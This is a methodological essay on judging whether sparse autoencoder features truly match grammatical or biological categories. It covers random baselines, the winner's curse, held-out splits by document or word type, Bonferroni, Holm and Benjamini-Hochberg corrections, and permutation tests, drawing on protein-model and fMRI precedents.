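Failed edits probably don't explain the declines, since all dictionary sizes were scored on the same pairs. But TAPAScore for removed objects can't exceed recall, because a feature that was off before the edit can't turn off. The average feature in a larger dictionary is on for fewer pictures, so some of the decline may come from features missing objects rather than tracking the wrong thing.

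The effect of dictionary size should carry over to text, since it comes from having more candidates, but the scores themselves will probably be different. The SAE that Bondielli and colleagues used is 32 times larger than the largest one here, and a treebank labels every token, whereas each picture has a single vector. Words also recur in the same form, which makes it much easier for a feature to match a category through word identity. A comparable test for grammar would change a word's category without changing the word. For example, a noun feature should be on for "drink" in "the drink" and off in "they drink".

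### Random dictionaries on text

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) makes a similar comparison on text. The corpus contains the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials, in which experts had marked 167 attributes such as pregnancy and allergy. Shen took activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared an SAE with 65,536 features, the same number of random directions, and the 4,096 entries of the activation vector ("neurons"). On each token, Shen kept the 24 largest activations from the SAE, the 24 largest from the random dictionary, and the two largest from the neurons. A feature's value for a trial was its highest activation on any token. For each attribute, Shen chose the best feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half.

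| Candidates | Mean F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Neurons | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

Training the SAE clearly helped, raising mean F1 by 0.18 over random directions (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.22). But random directions still exceeded 0.5 for 19 attributes. Luck in choosing features probably doesn't explain this, because the features were scored on different trials from those used to choose them. Some of the 19 attributes may simply be common, since a feature that is always active exceeds 0.5 for any attribute found in more than a third of the trials.

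Random directions can also detect an attribute without any luck in the sample. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The bound for the best of *m* scores applies here too:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{largest cosine}] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to the ideal direction has a cosine of about 0.074 with it. Suppose the means of determiners and other tokens are 10 standard deviations apart along the ideal direction, and both groups are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. Along the closest random direction, the means are still 0.74 standard deviations apart. If the threshold makes that direction active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, its F1 for a category of 1,000 tokens is about 0.26, well above the 0.14 that sampling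 luck produces. More text would not remove this advantage. A random dictionary's score therefore reflects more than chance, and subtracting it also removes real information that random directions pick up from the trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller gap. They froze part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest. The version with a frozen encoder is the relevant one for a best-match search, because the encoder determines where each feature activates. Freezing only the decoder fixes the directions used for reconstruction but still allows the encoder to be trained.

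For each concept, such as a profession, sentiment, language or news topic, Korznikov and colleagues selected the feature whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a classifier on it alone. In one comparison at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, accuracy was 0.70 for the fully trained SAE, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate such scores, since some of tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance.

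We can conclude little about strong grammatical matches from this near-tie. If we assume bell curves again, an accuracy of 0.65 on balanced data corresponds to an F1 of about 0.27 for a category with 10% of the tokens, and 0.70 to about 0.34. On average, neither dictionary had a good single detector for these concepts. A determiner feature with an F1 of 0.76 would be far above that range, and no one has tested whether a random dictionary could match it.

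Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. A poor match for a rare dependency relation could therefore mean that the SAE missed a direction that the model uses.

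### Models with random weights

Replacing the language model's weights tests whether a match depends on anything the model learned. *InterPLM* did this by shuffling the weights of a protein language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each sampled feature, another language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, these judgements were about as accurate for random weights as for trained ones, but the difference was larger in small models.

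Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ among its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

A feature that activates only on "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3. Entropy was generally lower in the random models, where features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers.

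A model with random weights still preserves word identity because a given token always enters the model as the same vector, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. In another control, Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving every occurrence of a token a new random vector. Feature descriptions then worked about as well as guessing.

A random model can therefore score well on closed-class tags. If one of its features detects "the" perfectly, its F1 for determiners is 0.67. A trained feature with an F1 of 0.76 scores only 0.09 higher, even if it responds to many different determiners. Such a small difference would mean that F1 barely separates the two features, but it wouldn't show that the trained feature only detects particular words. This is less of a problem for nouns, because no single noun makes up much of the category.

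Categories that depend on context should separate trained and random models more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on chess transformers with random weights recovered much less meaningful structure than SAEs on trained ones. One reason, Heap and colleagues suggest, is that concepts in language are rarer than concepts in chess and more closely aligned with the sparse structure of the input. Another likely reason is that a fact such as "there is a knight on f3" depends on the whole sequence of moves, so no single token reveals it. Whether a noun is a subject also depends on the rest of its sentence.

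Heap and colleagues also tested models that kept their trained token vectors but had random weights everywhere else. This control is especially useful for grammatical categories because similar words have similar token vectors. If a fully trained model scores no better than the control on nouns, the match could come entirely from those vectors.

Random labels can also show how much of a score comes from word identity alone. The random tags that Bondielli and colleagues gave to word forms follow the "control task" design that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for probes. For a best-match search, a researcher could build fake categories from random words, with the same number of words and similar frequencies as the real category. If one word accounts for half of a fake category's tokens, a feature for that word scores an F1 of 0.67, as a feature for "the" does for determiners. A real category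 stands out only if its best feature covers words that a random grouping would not put together.

### Matching how often features are on

Like the chance maximum, an untrained baseline should come from features that are on about as often as the trained ones. In an SAE with 131,072 features, 32 of them on per token, the average feature is on for between two and three of 10,000 tokens. A trained dictionary usually also has some features that are on much more often. If the untrained features all stayed close to the average, none could score well on a common category, even with perfect precision:

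| Tokens on per random feature | F1 if unrelated to determiners | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 700 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

With three tokens per feature, the baseline is practically zero, so subtracting it barely changes the scores. The last row uses no sparsity rule, so a random direction is positive on about half of all tokens. That baseline is at least 0.17, but it comes mostly from features that are active far too often to resemble trained ones.

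Matching the number of features per token does not solve this. For each token, Shen's rules kept about the same small share of random directions and neurons, but 38,115 of the 65,536 random directions appeared in between 1% and 50% of the clinical-trial protocols used for training, compared with 96 of the 4,096 neurons. The neurons' low F1 may therefore partly reflect the rule that kept only two per token. The correction by Klotz and colleagues has the same weakness because it subtracts the untrained score without adjusting for how often individual features are active.

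A better baseline pairs each trained feature with a random direction. The researcher projects every token's activation vector onto that direction and sets a threshold so that the direction is active on exactly as many tokens as the trained feature. The researcher then searches these matched directions for each category's best match, as with the trained features, and repeats this with new random draws to measure how much the baseline varies. If the original search tries several thresholds per trained feature, each random direction needs a matching threshold for each one.

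## Choosing the feature on one set of data and scoring it on another

A researcher can pick a feature by searching one set of text, the discovery set, and then score it again on text that played no part in the search, the held-out set. The score will drop on the held-out set if the feature was picked because of accidents in the discovery set, but it should stay about the same if the feature was picked because of the kind of token it responds to.

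### Why the winning score is too high

Let $\theta_i$ be the F1 that feature *i* would reach on an unlimited amount of similar text. On a finite discovery set, its score is $S_i=\theta_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. For a feature chosen in advance, luck averages roughly zero. But the search returns the feature $i^*$ with the largest $S_i$, and good luck makes a feature more likely to win, so the winner's luck averages more than zero. This is the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In symbols:

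$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{i^*}]\;\le\;\max_i \theta_i\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i S_i\big]$$

The left inequality holds because the chosen feature can't be truly better than the best one. The right one holds because the largest measured score is at least as large as the measured score of the truly best feature, whose sampling error averages zero. On average, the best-match score on the discovery set therefore overstates the true scores of both the chosen feature and the best feature in the dictionary.

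The sampling error in the held-out set is independent of the choice of feature, so the chosen feature's held-out score averages $\theta_{i^*}$. F1 is a ratio, so a small bias remains in small samples even for a fixed feature. The held-out score doesn't measure the features that were not chosen, and one of them may be better.

How large the curse is depends on how noisy the scores are and how close the competition is. If tokens are independent, a feature with an F1 of *F* has a standard deviation of about

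$$\mathrm{sd}(F_1)\approx(2-F)\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{2n}}$$

where *n* = TP + FP + FN, the number of tokens that are in the category, have the feature on, or both. With *n* = 200 and an F1 of 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.03. If ten features all have a true F1 of 0.70 and independent luck, the winner averages 0.75 on the discovery set and 0.70 on the held-out set.

In the invented corpus with 1,000 determiners, by contrast, the winner's curse is negligible. The best feature has an F1 of 0.76 and the feature for "the" has 0.67. That gap is about five times its standard deviation, so the same feature would score highest on almost any sample. The effect is much larger in the search for a category with five tokens in 500, where luck alone often produced an F1 of 0.6. Those features would average 0.01 on fresh text.

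The held-out set removes the bias only if the researcher fixes the SAE, the layer, the feature, the threshold and the rules for aligning tokens and choosing negative examples before using it. The threshold should be a number in activation units, not a fraction of the feature's maximum, because that maximum changes with the text. If the researcher picks the best of five thresholds on the held-out set, the score can rise by up to 1.2 standard deviations through luck. If the researcher changes the alignment rule after a disappointing held-out score and tries again, the held-out set becomes a second discovery set.

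### A precedent from protein models

Elana Simon and James Zou used this design in *InterPLM*, their study of ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. Instead of a treebank, they took their labels from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. Swiss-Prot records, for example, which stretches of a protein form a binding site or a zinc finger (a small structure that contains zinc). Simon and Zou turned these annotations into 433 yes/no concepts for each amino acid.

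They took 50,000 proteins and split them at random into 25,000 for validation, which served as the discovery set, and 25,000 for testing. They then made their choices in this order:

1. They trained 20 SAEs for each of the model's six layers, each with 10,240 features. On a fifth of the validation proteins, they found the best F1 for each of 135 concepts, averaged these scores, and kept the SAE with the highest average at each layer.
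2. On the full validation set, they scored every feature against every concept at five thresholds between 0 and 0.8, after scaling each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each concept, they took the feature with the highest validation F1 and reported its F1 on the test set.
4. They also listed every pair of a feature and a concept with an F1 above 0.5 on the validation set, and counted those that exceeded 0.5 on the test set too.

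The validation data influenced the choice of both the SAE and the feature. This does not bias the test scores, because both choices came before the test.

Requiring a high score in both halves filters out most lucky matches. Each layer has about 4.4 million pairs of features and concepts. If an unrelated pair had one chance in 10,000 of exceeding 0.5 at its best threshold, about 440 pairs would pass on the validation set by luck alone. The chance of passing twice would be one in 100 million, so the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.04. However, the scores of the surviving pairs are again slightly too high on average, because the filter removed pairs with bad luck on the test set. Step 3 avoids this by reporting every concept's test score, however low.

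| Candidates | Most matches in one layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 | up to 143 |
| Neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, shuffled model weights | 0 | 0 |

The later version in *Nature Methods* reports fewer features. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for judging genetic variants, cites it for 2,309 features, with the counts of 46 neurons and 143 concepts unchanged.

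The contrast between 2,548 features and 46 neurons looks larger than it is, since each layer has only 320 neurons. About 14% of the neurons matched a concept, compared with 25% of the features. The number of concepts matched is a better comparison, though the SAE still had 32 times as many candidates for each concept. The number of candidates can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled model's SAEs had just as many features and none of them matched a database concept.

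Hundreds of features in the shuffled model matched single amino acids, such as glycine. Amino acids stay detectable in a shuffled model just as "the" does in a language model with random weights, so this is the protein version of the word-form confound. The trained model had such features too, and the three best for glycine had F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. These matches would hold under any random split, because glycine is the same in the test proteins as in the validation proteins.

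Scoring on held-out data also can't correct for a lenient metric, because the same metric is applied to both sets. Simon and Zou describe a feature that is on at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. On the 45 such domains in the test set, its precision was 1.0. Its recall was 0.011 per amino acid but 1.0 per domain. They used the per-domain recall, so its F1 was 1.0 instead of 0.02.

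A more serious weakness is the random split of the proteins. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, and a random split puts members of the same family in both halves. A feature that detects one family's shared sequence will then score well on both, even if it has no general relation to the concept. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raises the question of whether the proteins that activate one feature, said to detect a class of enzymes, simply have similar sequences.

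*From conservation scores to language models* describes the same problem in tools that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. If variants of one gene are in both the training and the test data, a tool can score well by learning that variants of that gene are usually harmful, without assessing the individual variant. The remedy is to group proteins by similarity, for instance putting sequences more than 50% similar in one group, and to assign each whole group to either the training or the test data. Some tools did much worse once researchers removed the overlap.

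Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, moved further from the original data by looking at unannotated proteins known from DNA in environmental samples. Of 10,240 features, 615 were active on parts of these proteins with consistently similar structures, and the researchers used these features to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to known ones. The 615 is not comparable with 2,548 because the criterion was structural similarity, not F1. But the test is harder than a random split because the proteins come from a different source.

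Silberg and colleagues also found at least 491 annotations missing from CATH, a database of protein structures. Where a label is missing, a correct activation counts as a false positive, and a random split spreads such errors over both halves. Treebank labels can cause a similar problem. Bondielli and colleagues point out that annotators tag words as varied as "like", "well" and "God" as interjections when speakers use them that way. A feature that responds to a narrower range of interjections would lose recall in both halves.

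### Splitting a treebank

The natural unit for splitting a treebank is the document. Tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and particular names, and the model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. If a researcher assigns tokens to the two sets at random, the held-out set contains neighbours of the tokens used to choose the feature.

Suppose a corpus has 200 numerals, 120 of them in one long recipe, and a feature for recipes is active on 150 tokens, all in the recipe, including its 120 numerals. A split by token puts half of the recipe on each side, and the feature's F1 is about 0.69 on both. If the researcher instead splits by document, and the discovery set gets the recipe and 40 of the other numerals, the F1 is 0.77 on the discovery set and zero on the held-out set, which has the remaining 40 numerals. The 118 features that *Null Controls*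 matched to "send" in a single article would also have passed a split by token. Documents that repeat each other's text, such as legal notices with the same standard clauses, should go on the same side.

Splitting the data into two parts is enough if the researcher reports every SAE and layer, or picks one on the discovery set, as Simon and Zou did. But their SAEs all had the same number of features. When SAEs differ in size, the discovery score favours the larger one because it has more candidate features. A fair comparison requires data that were not used to select the features. If the researcher compares the SAEs on the held-out set and reports the winner's score, that score is again inflated by the winner's curse. With 32 equally good layers and a standard deviation of 0.02, the winning layer's score would be up to 0.04 too high. To avoid this, the researcher can split the data into three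 parts, choosing a feature and threshold for each SAE on the discovery set, choosing between SAEs on a comparison set, and scoring only the winner on the held-out set.

Each part also needs enough examples of every category. For a feature with an F1 of about 0.76, the formula for the standard deviation gives a 95% interval of ±0.10 with 50 examples of the category and ±0.05 with 200. The GUM training split has 281 symbols. At the same rate, the 74,874 tokens outside it would contain about 119, or 60 in each of two equal parts. That is barely enough to distinguish a good match from a moderate one. *InterPLM* kept only concepts with more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 amino acids in the validation set. With 11 domains, one domain changes recall by nine percentage points. A minimum for a treebank should set a number of documents too, because examples cluster. The researcher should choose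 the minimum before seeing any scores and apply it to each part.

The interval itself should also treat documents as the units. The bootstrap does this by resampling. The researcher draws documents from the held-out set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some documents appear twice and others not at all. The researcher then adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives, computes F1, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. A small example shows why this matters:

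| Held-out document (invented figures) | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 60 | 5 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Academic article | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Blog post | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.73 |
| Chat log | 10 | 5 | 60 | 0.24 |
| All four | 160 | 30 | 120 | 0.68 |

If the tokens were independent, the standard deviation of the overall F1 would be 0.025. Resampling documents gives about 0.10, because a draw that leaves out the chat log scores much higher than one that includes it twice. Four documents are too few for a reliable interval, and with so few the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. But the example shows how much an interval based on tokens can understate the uncertainty.

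The feature stays fixed during this resampling. Resampling the discovery documents and repeating the whole search each time instead measures how often the same feature scores best. If the best feature keeps changing, several features are about equally good, and the choice of one of them means little.

For each category, a report should give both the discovery score and the held-out score with its interval. A large drop indicates that luck or a few documents influenced the choice of feature. A score that stays the same rules this out, as it largely did for the groups of features that Bondielli and colleagues chose on the training split. The report should also include categories with poor held-out scores, because leaving them out means selecting again, this time on the held-out data.

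### What a feature for "the" does on new text

On a new set of documents, the feature for "the" will again have an F1 of about 0.67 for determiners. Splitting the data by document removes accidents of the sample, but the word-form confound remains because it is a regular property of English. Detecting it requires held-out data with a different mix of word forms from the discovery data.

One option is to split by word type, so that all occurrences of a word, whatever their tags, fall on the same side. For example, every "dog" might be used to choose the feature and every "cat" to score it. A feature chosen because it detects particular nouns will then be off for the held-out nouns. Forms such as "dog" and "dogs" should stay together, for the same reason that biologists keep similar proteins together. Combining this with a split by document tests the feature on words and texts that weren't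 used to choose it, though the language model and the SAE were probably trained on all of the words.

This works well for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which have thousands of types. Adverbs are harder because many end in "-ly". A feature for that ending would also fire on new adverbs without representing adverbs as a class. Scoring it on "friendly", an adjective, and "soon", an adverb without the ending, would reveal this.

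For determiners, a split by word type can give the wrong answer. Suppose the dictionary contains the feature for "the" and a general feature that fires on 65% of the uses of every determiner, with 50 false positives. The researcher puts "the" and "this" on the discovery side and all other determiners on the held-out side, and the false positives divide equally between the two sides.

| Feature (invented figures) | F1 on "the" and "this" | F1 on the other determiners |
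|---|---|---|
| On only for "the" | 0.92 | 0 |
| On for 65% of every determiner | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The search chooses the feature for "the", which then scores zero on the other set. The researcher would conclude that the match does not generalise, which is true of the chosen feature but not of the dictionary. If "the" had been in the other set, a different feature might have won. With so few types, the result depends mostly on which set one or two words fall into, however much text is used.

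Holding out genres helps catch features that track topic instead of the linguistic category. In a treebank with several genres, such as GUM, a researcher can choose the feature on all genres but one, score it on the remaining genre, and repeat this for each genre. The recipe feature would fail on a held-out genre with no recipes. Base rates differ between genres, which by itself changes F1, so the researcher should also report recall and the false-positive rate for each genre. Holding out genres hardly helps with closed classes, because words like "the" are common in every genre.

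The most direct test of the confound uses words that belong to more than one category, such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. For each such word *w*, the researcher computes

$$\Delta_w=\Pr(\text{on}\mid w\text{ as a noun})-\Pr(\text{on}\mid w\text{ as a verb})$$

and averages over words. If a noun feature is on for 18 of 20 noun uses of "drink" and 3 of 30 verb uses, the difference is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A feature for the word "drink" is on in both cases and gets zero.

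A high value shows that the feature uses context, though the context could be simple. A feature that is on for any word after "the" would correctly separate "the drink" from "they drink". Testing it on noun uses in other positions, such as "a cold drink" or "a bottle of drink", would reveal the problem because the feature would be off for them.

Closed classes are a problem here too. "The" is almost always a determiner, so the test excludes it, even though it makes up half of the class. "That" and "this" remain, but their category usually depends on the next word: "that" is a determiner in "that dog barks" and a pronoun in "that is a dog". The model has no access to the next word when it processes "that". The same problem arises with "after", which is a preposition in "after lunch" and a subordinating conjunction in "after we ate". Even an ideal feature would therefore fail on many of these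 words. The category of "drink", by contrast, is usually clear from the preceding words.

For a closed class, a researcher can instead report recall for each word, since the list is short. The two features for determiners then look quite different, although their overall F1 scores, 0.76 and 0.67, are not far apart:

| Word (invented figures) | Uses | General feature on | Feature for "the" on |
|---|---|---|---|
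| the | 500 | 325 | 500 |
| a, an | 230 | 150 | 0 |
| this | 90 | 58 | 0 |
| all others | 180 | 117 | 0 |

Such a table, computed on held-out documents, shows whether a match depends on one word. It doesn't show whether the words have anything in common beyond being frequent and short, so the feature's false positives on words like "of" and "to" should appear next to it.

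## Correcting for the number of comparisons

A correction for multiple comparisons addresses how likely a search through the whole dictionary is to find a feature as good as the chosen one by luck. A held-out score only estimates how well the chosen feature detects its category. The correction can use the same data as the search, which helps with rare tags that have too few examples to split.

Most corrections start from a feature's p-value, the probability that a feature unrelated to the category would score at least as high. One unrelated feature in 20 has a p-value below 0.05, so a dictionary with 130,246 active features would produce about 6,500 false matches per category at that threshold.

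### Counting the tests

The family is the set of tests that a correction covers. For a best-match search, it should contain every combination of feature, category and threshold that the researcher could have reported. With 130,246 features, 17 tags and five thresholds, that is about 11 million tests. The family should also include tests on layers and alignment rules that the researcher tried and then dropped.

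Testing on held-out data leaves far fewer comparisons to correct for. The researcher has already fixed one feature and one threshold per tag, so only 17 tests remain, but the search can use only part of the treebank.

### Bonferroni and Holm

A family-wise error is at least one false positive anywhere in the family. The Bonferroni correction keeps its probability below α by requiring each of the *m* tests to meet

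$$p\le\frac{\alpha}{m}=\frac{0.05}{11{,}070{,}910}\approx4.5\times10^{-9}$$

This correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. It holds no matter how strongly the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when many of them are nearly the same, such as tests of one feature at neighbouring thresholds.

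Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer matches. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With 11 million comparisons the gain is tiny, because the limit has risen by only 0.009% after 1,000 matches have passed.

Both methods need valid p-values. The hypergeometric formula gives one for each feature, but it treats tokens as independent. In the earlier example, the 20 category tokens fall in five blocks of four, in a corpus of 10,000 tokens. Suppose a feature is also on for five whole blocks, two of which it shares with the category. The p-value is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ if we count tokens, which passes easily, but about 3 × 10⁻⁵ if we count blocks, which fails by a wide margin.

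### Benjamini-Hochberg for lists of features

Sometimes the researcher wants a list of all features related to determiners and can accept a few mistakes on it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls it, in steps that *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) sets out:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
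2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with *k*α/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Accept the results at ranks 1 to *k*, including any that missed their own limits.

The table applies all three methods to five invented p-values with α = 0.05.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
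| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts one result, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Many papers report q-values instead of limits. A result's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which the method would accept it.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections can also give similar results. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) compared eight factors with 50 gene sets, which makes 400 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. Three matches passed that threshold, and Benjamini-Hochberg would have added one more.

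The false discovery rate describes a whole list of features, so it is poorly suited to a best-match score. If 5,000 features pass for determiners at a rate of 5%, about 250 of them may be false, and the researcher cannot tell from the rate whether the top one is. The standard method of controlling the rate also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. A version that allows any dependence among *m* tests divides the significance thresholds by about ln *m* + 0.58, which is about 12 for 130,246 features.

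### The permutation test on the maximum

A best-match score is a maximum, so the natural comparison is with other maxima. The permutation test, which Westfall and Young developed in 1993, works as follows for one category:

1. Run the full search with the real labels and record the best F1, $M_0$.
2. Reassign the labels at random, leaving the activations unchanged.
3. Repeat the full search over all features and thresholds, and record the new best F1.
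4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *B* permuted bests, $M_1,\dots,M_B$.
5. Compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: M_b\ge M_0\}}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, as *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling* also does.

The test controls the family-wise error rate because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest score passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain scans. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) adds that the scores need not be independent, so correlated features and overlapping thresholds require no separate adjustment.

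A single permutation run can also be used to test the runners-up, since any feature whose F1 exceeds the 95th percentile of the permuted best scores passes at the 5% level. The statistic must be the same for the real and permuted data. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the largest real difference, 31.55, belonged to a feature that ranked only 15th on the score used to choose features, while the top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87. Both are far above the permuted maxima, 95% of which lay between 0.60 and 3.34, so the choice of statistic doesn't change the conclusion there.

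With *B* permutations, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(*B* + 1). For the 200 permutations in *Steering grids*, the minimum is just under 0.005. Testing 17 tags separately with a Bonferroni correction requires p-values of at most 0.0029, and therefore at least 339 permutations. *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods* gives 10,000 as an example of a sufficient number. Estimating a separate permutation p-value for each of the 11 million combinations and then applying Bonferroni would require about 221 million permutations.

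Taking one maximum over all tags would avoid the second correction, but chance F1 is higher for common tags, so the threshold would come from nouns and a good match for a rare tag could fall below it. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes an alternative that records the smallest p-value in each permutation, since p-values are on the same scale for every tag. But with 1,000 permutations, about 130 unrelated features would tie for the smallest possible p-value on each tag. The minimum would then almost never distinguish a real match from luck, and testing each tag separately is simpler.

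The computation is manageable because the activations are sparse. The GUM training split has 177,410 tokens, so a full table of tokens and features would have 23 billion cells, but only 5.7 million of them are nonzero if 32 features are on per token. The language model has to run only once. Relabelling changes the number of true positives but not the number of tokens on which a feature is on, so each permutation requires one pass through the nonzero cells. That pass covers all tags and thresholds, because every word has exactly one tag and the researcher can sort the activations into threshold ranges in advance. A thousand permutations take about 5.7 billion additions and 11 billion F1 calculations, which a single computer can do. The researcher needs to store only the best F1 for each tag in each permutation, which is 17,000 values.

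### What to shuffle

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled arrangements would be as likely as the real one when the feature and the category are unrelated. Single tokens rarely meet this condition, called exchangeability, because neighbouring words share a phrase, a sentence and a topic. Brain scans have the same problem because each scan resembles the previous one. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* therefore advises studies of groups to treat whole subjects, rather than single scans, as exchangeable.

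| What the researcher shuffles | What stays the same | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of single tokens | The base rate | Luck, if tokens are independent |
| Whole stretches of labels | Runs and clusters of labels | Luck, even if tokens cluster |
| Labels within each sentence | The count of category words per sentence | A match based on topic alone |
| Labels of word types | Each word's occurrences | A match based on one frequent word |

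Shuffling single tokens makes the test too lenient. In the example with five blocks, a feature with an F1 of 0.25 would pass, because token shuffles almost never produce a best score above 0.20. The same feature would fail if the shuffles moved whole blocks, because those nearly always produce a best score of 0.40 or more.

Sentences and documents are the obvious blocks in a treebank, but their lengths differ. One solution is to swap label sequences between sentences with the same number of tokens. Each label keeps its position in the sentence, so the permuted scores still include matches from a feature that fires on first words. However, swapping sentences breaks up clusters of labels that extend over a whole document. To preserve those, the researcher can shift all the labels along the corpus by a random number of tokens and move any that run past the end to the start. Swapping whole documents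 works only if their lengths are similar and there are enough of them. Four documents have only 24 arrangements, so the p-value could never fall below 0.04.

Shuffling the category labels within each sentence controls for topic. A feature that is on for every word of a recipe has the same F1 for numerals before and after the shuffle, because each sentence keeps its number of numerals.

Shuffling tokens, stretches or the labels within a sentence can't detect the word-form confound, because the random labels fall on "the" only occasionally. Shuffling the labels of word types can detect it, because it compares the real category with fake ones built from words of similar frequency, as in a control task. This works well for nouns, but few English words are as common as "the", so fake determiner categories will often lack a word that dominant and the test will be too easy to pass.

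### The dispute over correlations in brain imaging

A functional brain scan divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and many studies search them for activity related to a task or a trait. This poses almost the same statistical problem as searching a dictionary of features. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002), by Nichols and Holmes, presented permutation testing as a flexible solution that requires few assumptions but more computation. It gave results similar to those of the usual parametric methods when their assumptions held.

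A corrected test can establish that a relation exists, but the winning score may still be much too high. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued this about correlations between brain activity and personality in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They estimated that measurement error should keep such correlations below about 0.74, yet many published ones were higher. Of 53 articles whose authors answered their survey, 28 had selected voxels that correlated with a behavioural measure and then reported the correlation in the same data.

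Vul and colleagues reproduced the effect with pure noise. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, they generated random values for ten subjects and 10,000 voxels, and kept the voxels whose correlation with a random behavioural score passed p < 0.01. With ten subjects, only voxels with a correlation above 0.7 could pass, so the selected voxels always showed a strong correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the same error in other kinds of brain analysis and called it circular analysis. To avoid it, Vul and colleagues propose selecting the voxels on half of the data and measuring their correlations on the other half.

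Several replies disputed how serious the problem was. Jabbi and colleagues argued that researchers had already corrected their thresholds for the number of voxels, according to Statmodeling (2009), a statistics blog. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended the search as a valid single step that identifies regions with a reliable correlation. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations”*, objected that the criticism cast unfair suspicion on sound methods and repeated points the field already knew. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) called the problem a form of selection bias, neither new nor specific to brain imaging.

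These replies defend the existence of a correlation more than its size. Vul and colleagues accept that a properly corrected test should establish a nonzero correlation, though they doubt some of the corrections in use. Their stronger point is that readers take a correlation as a measure of how closely two things are related. Readers also take F1 as a measure of how closely a feature matches a category, and correcting the p-value does not make the discovery score a reliable estimate of that match.

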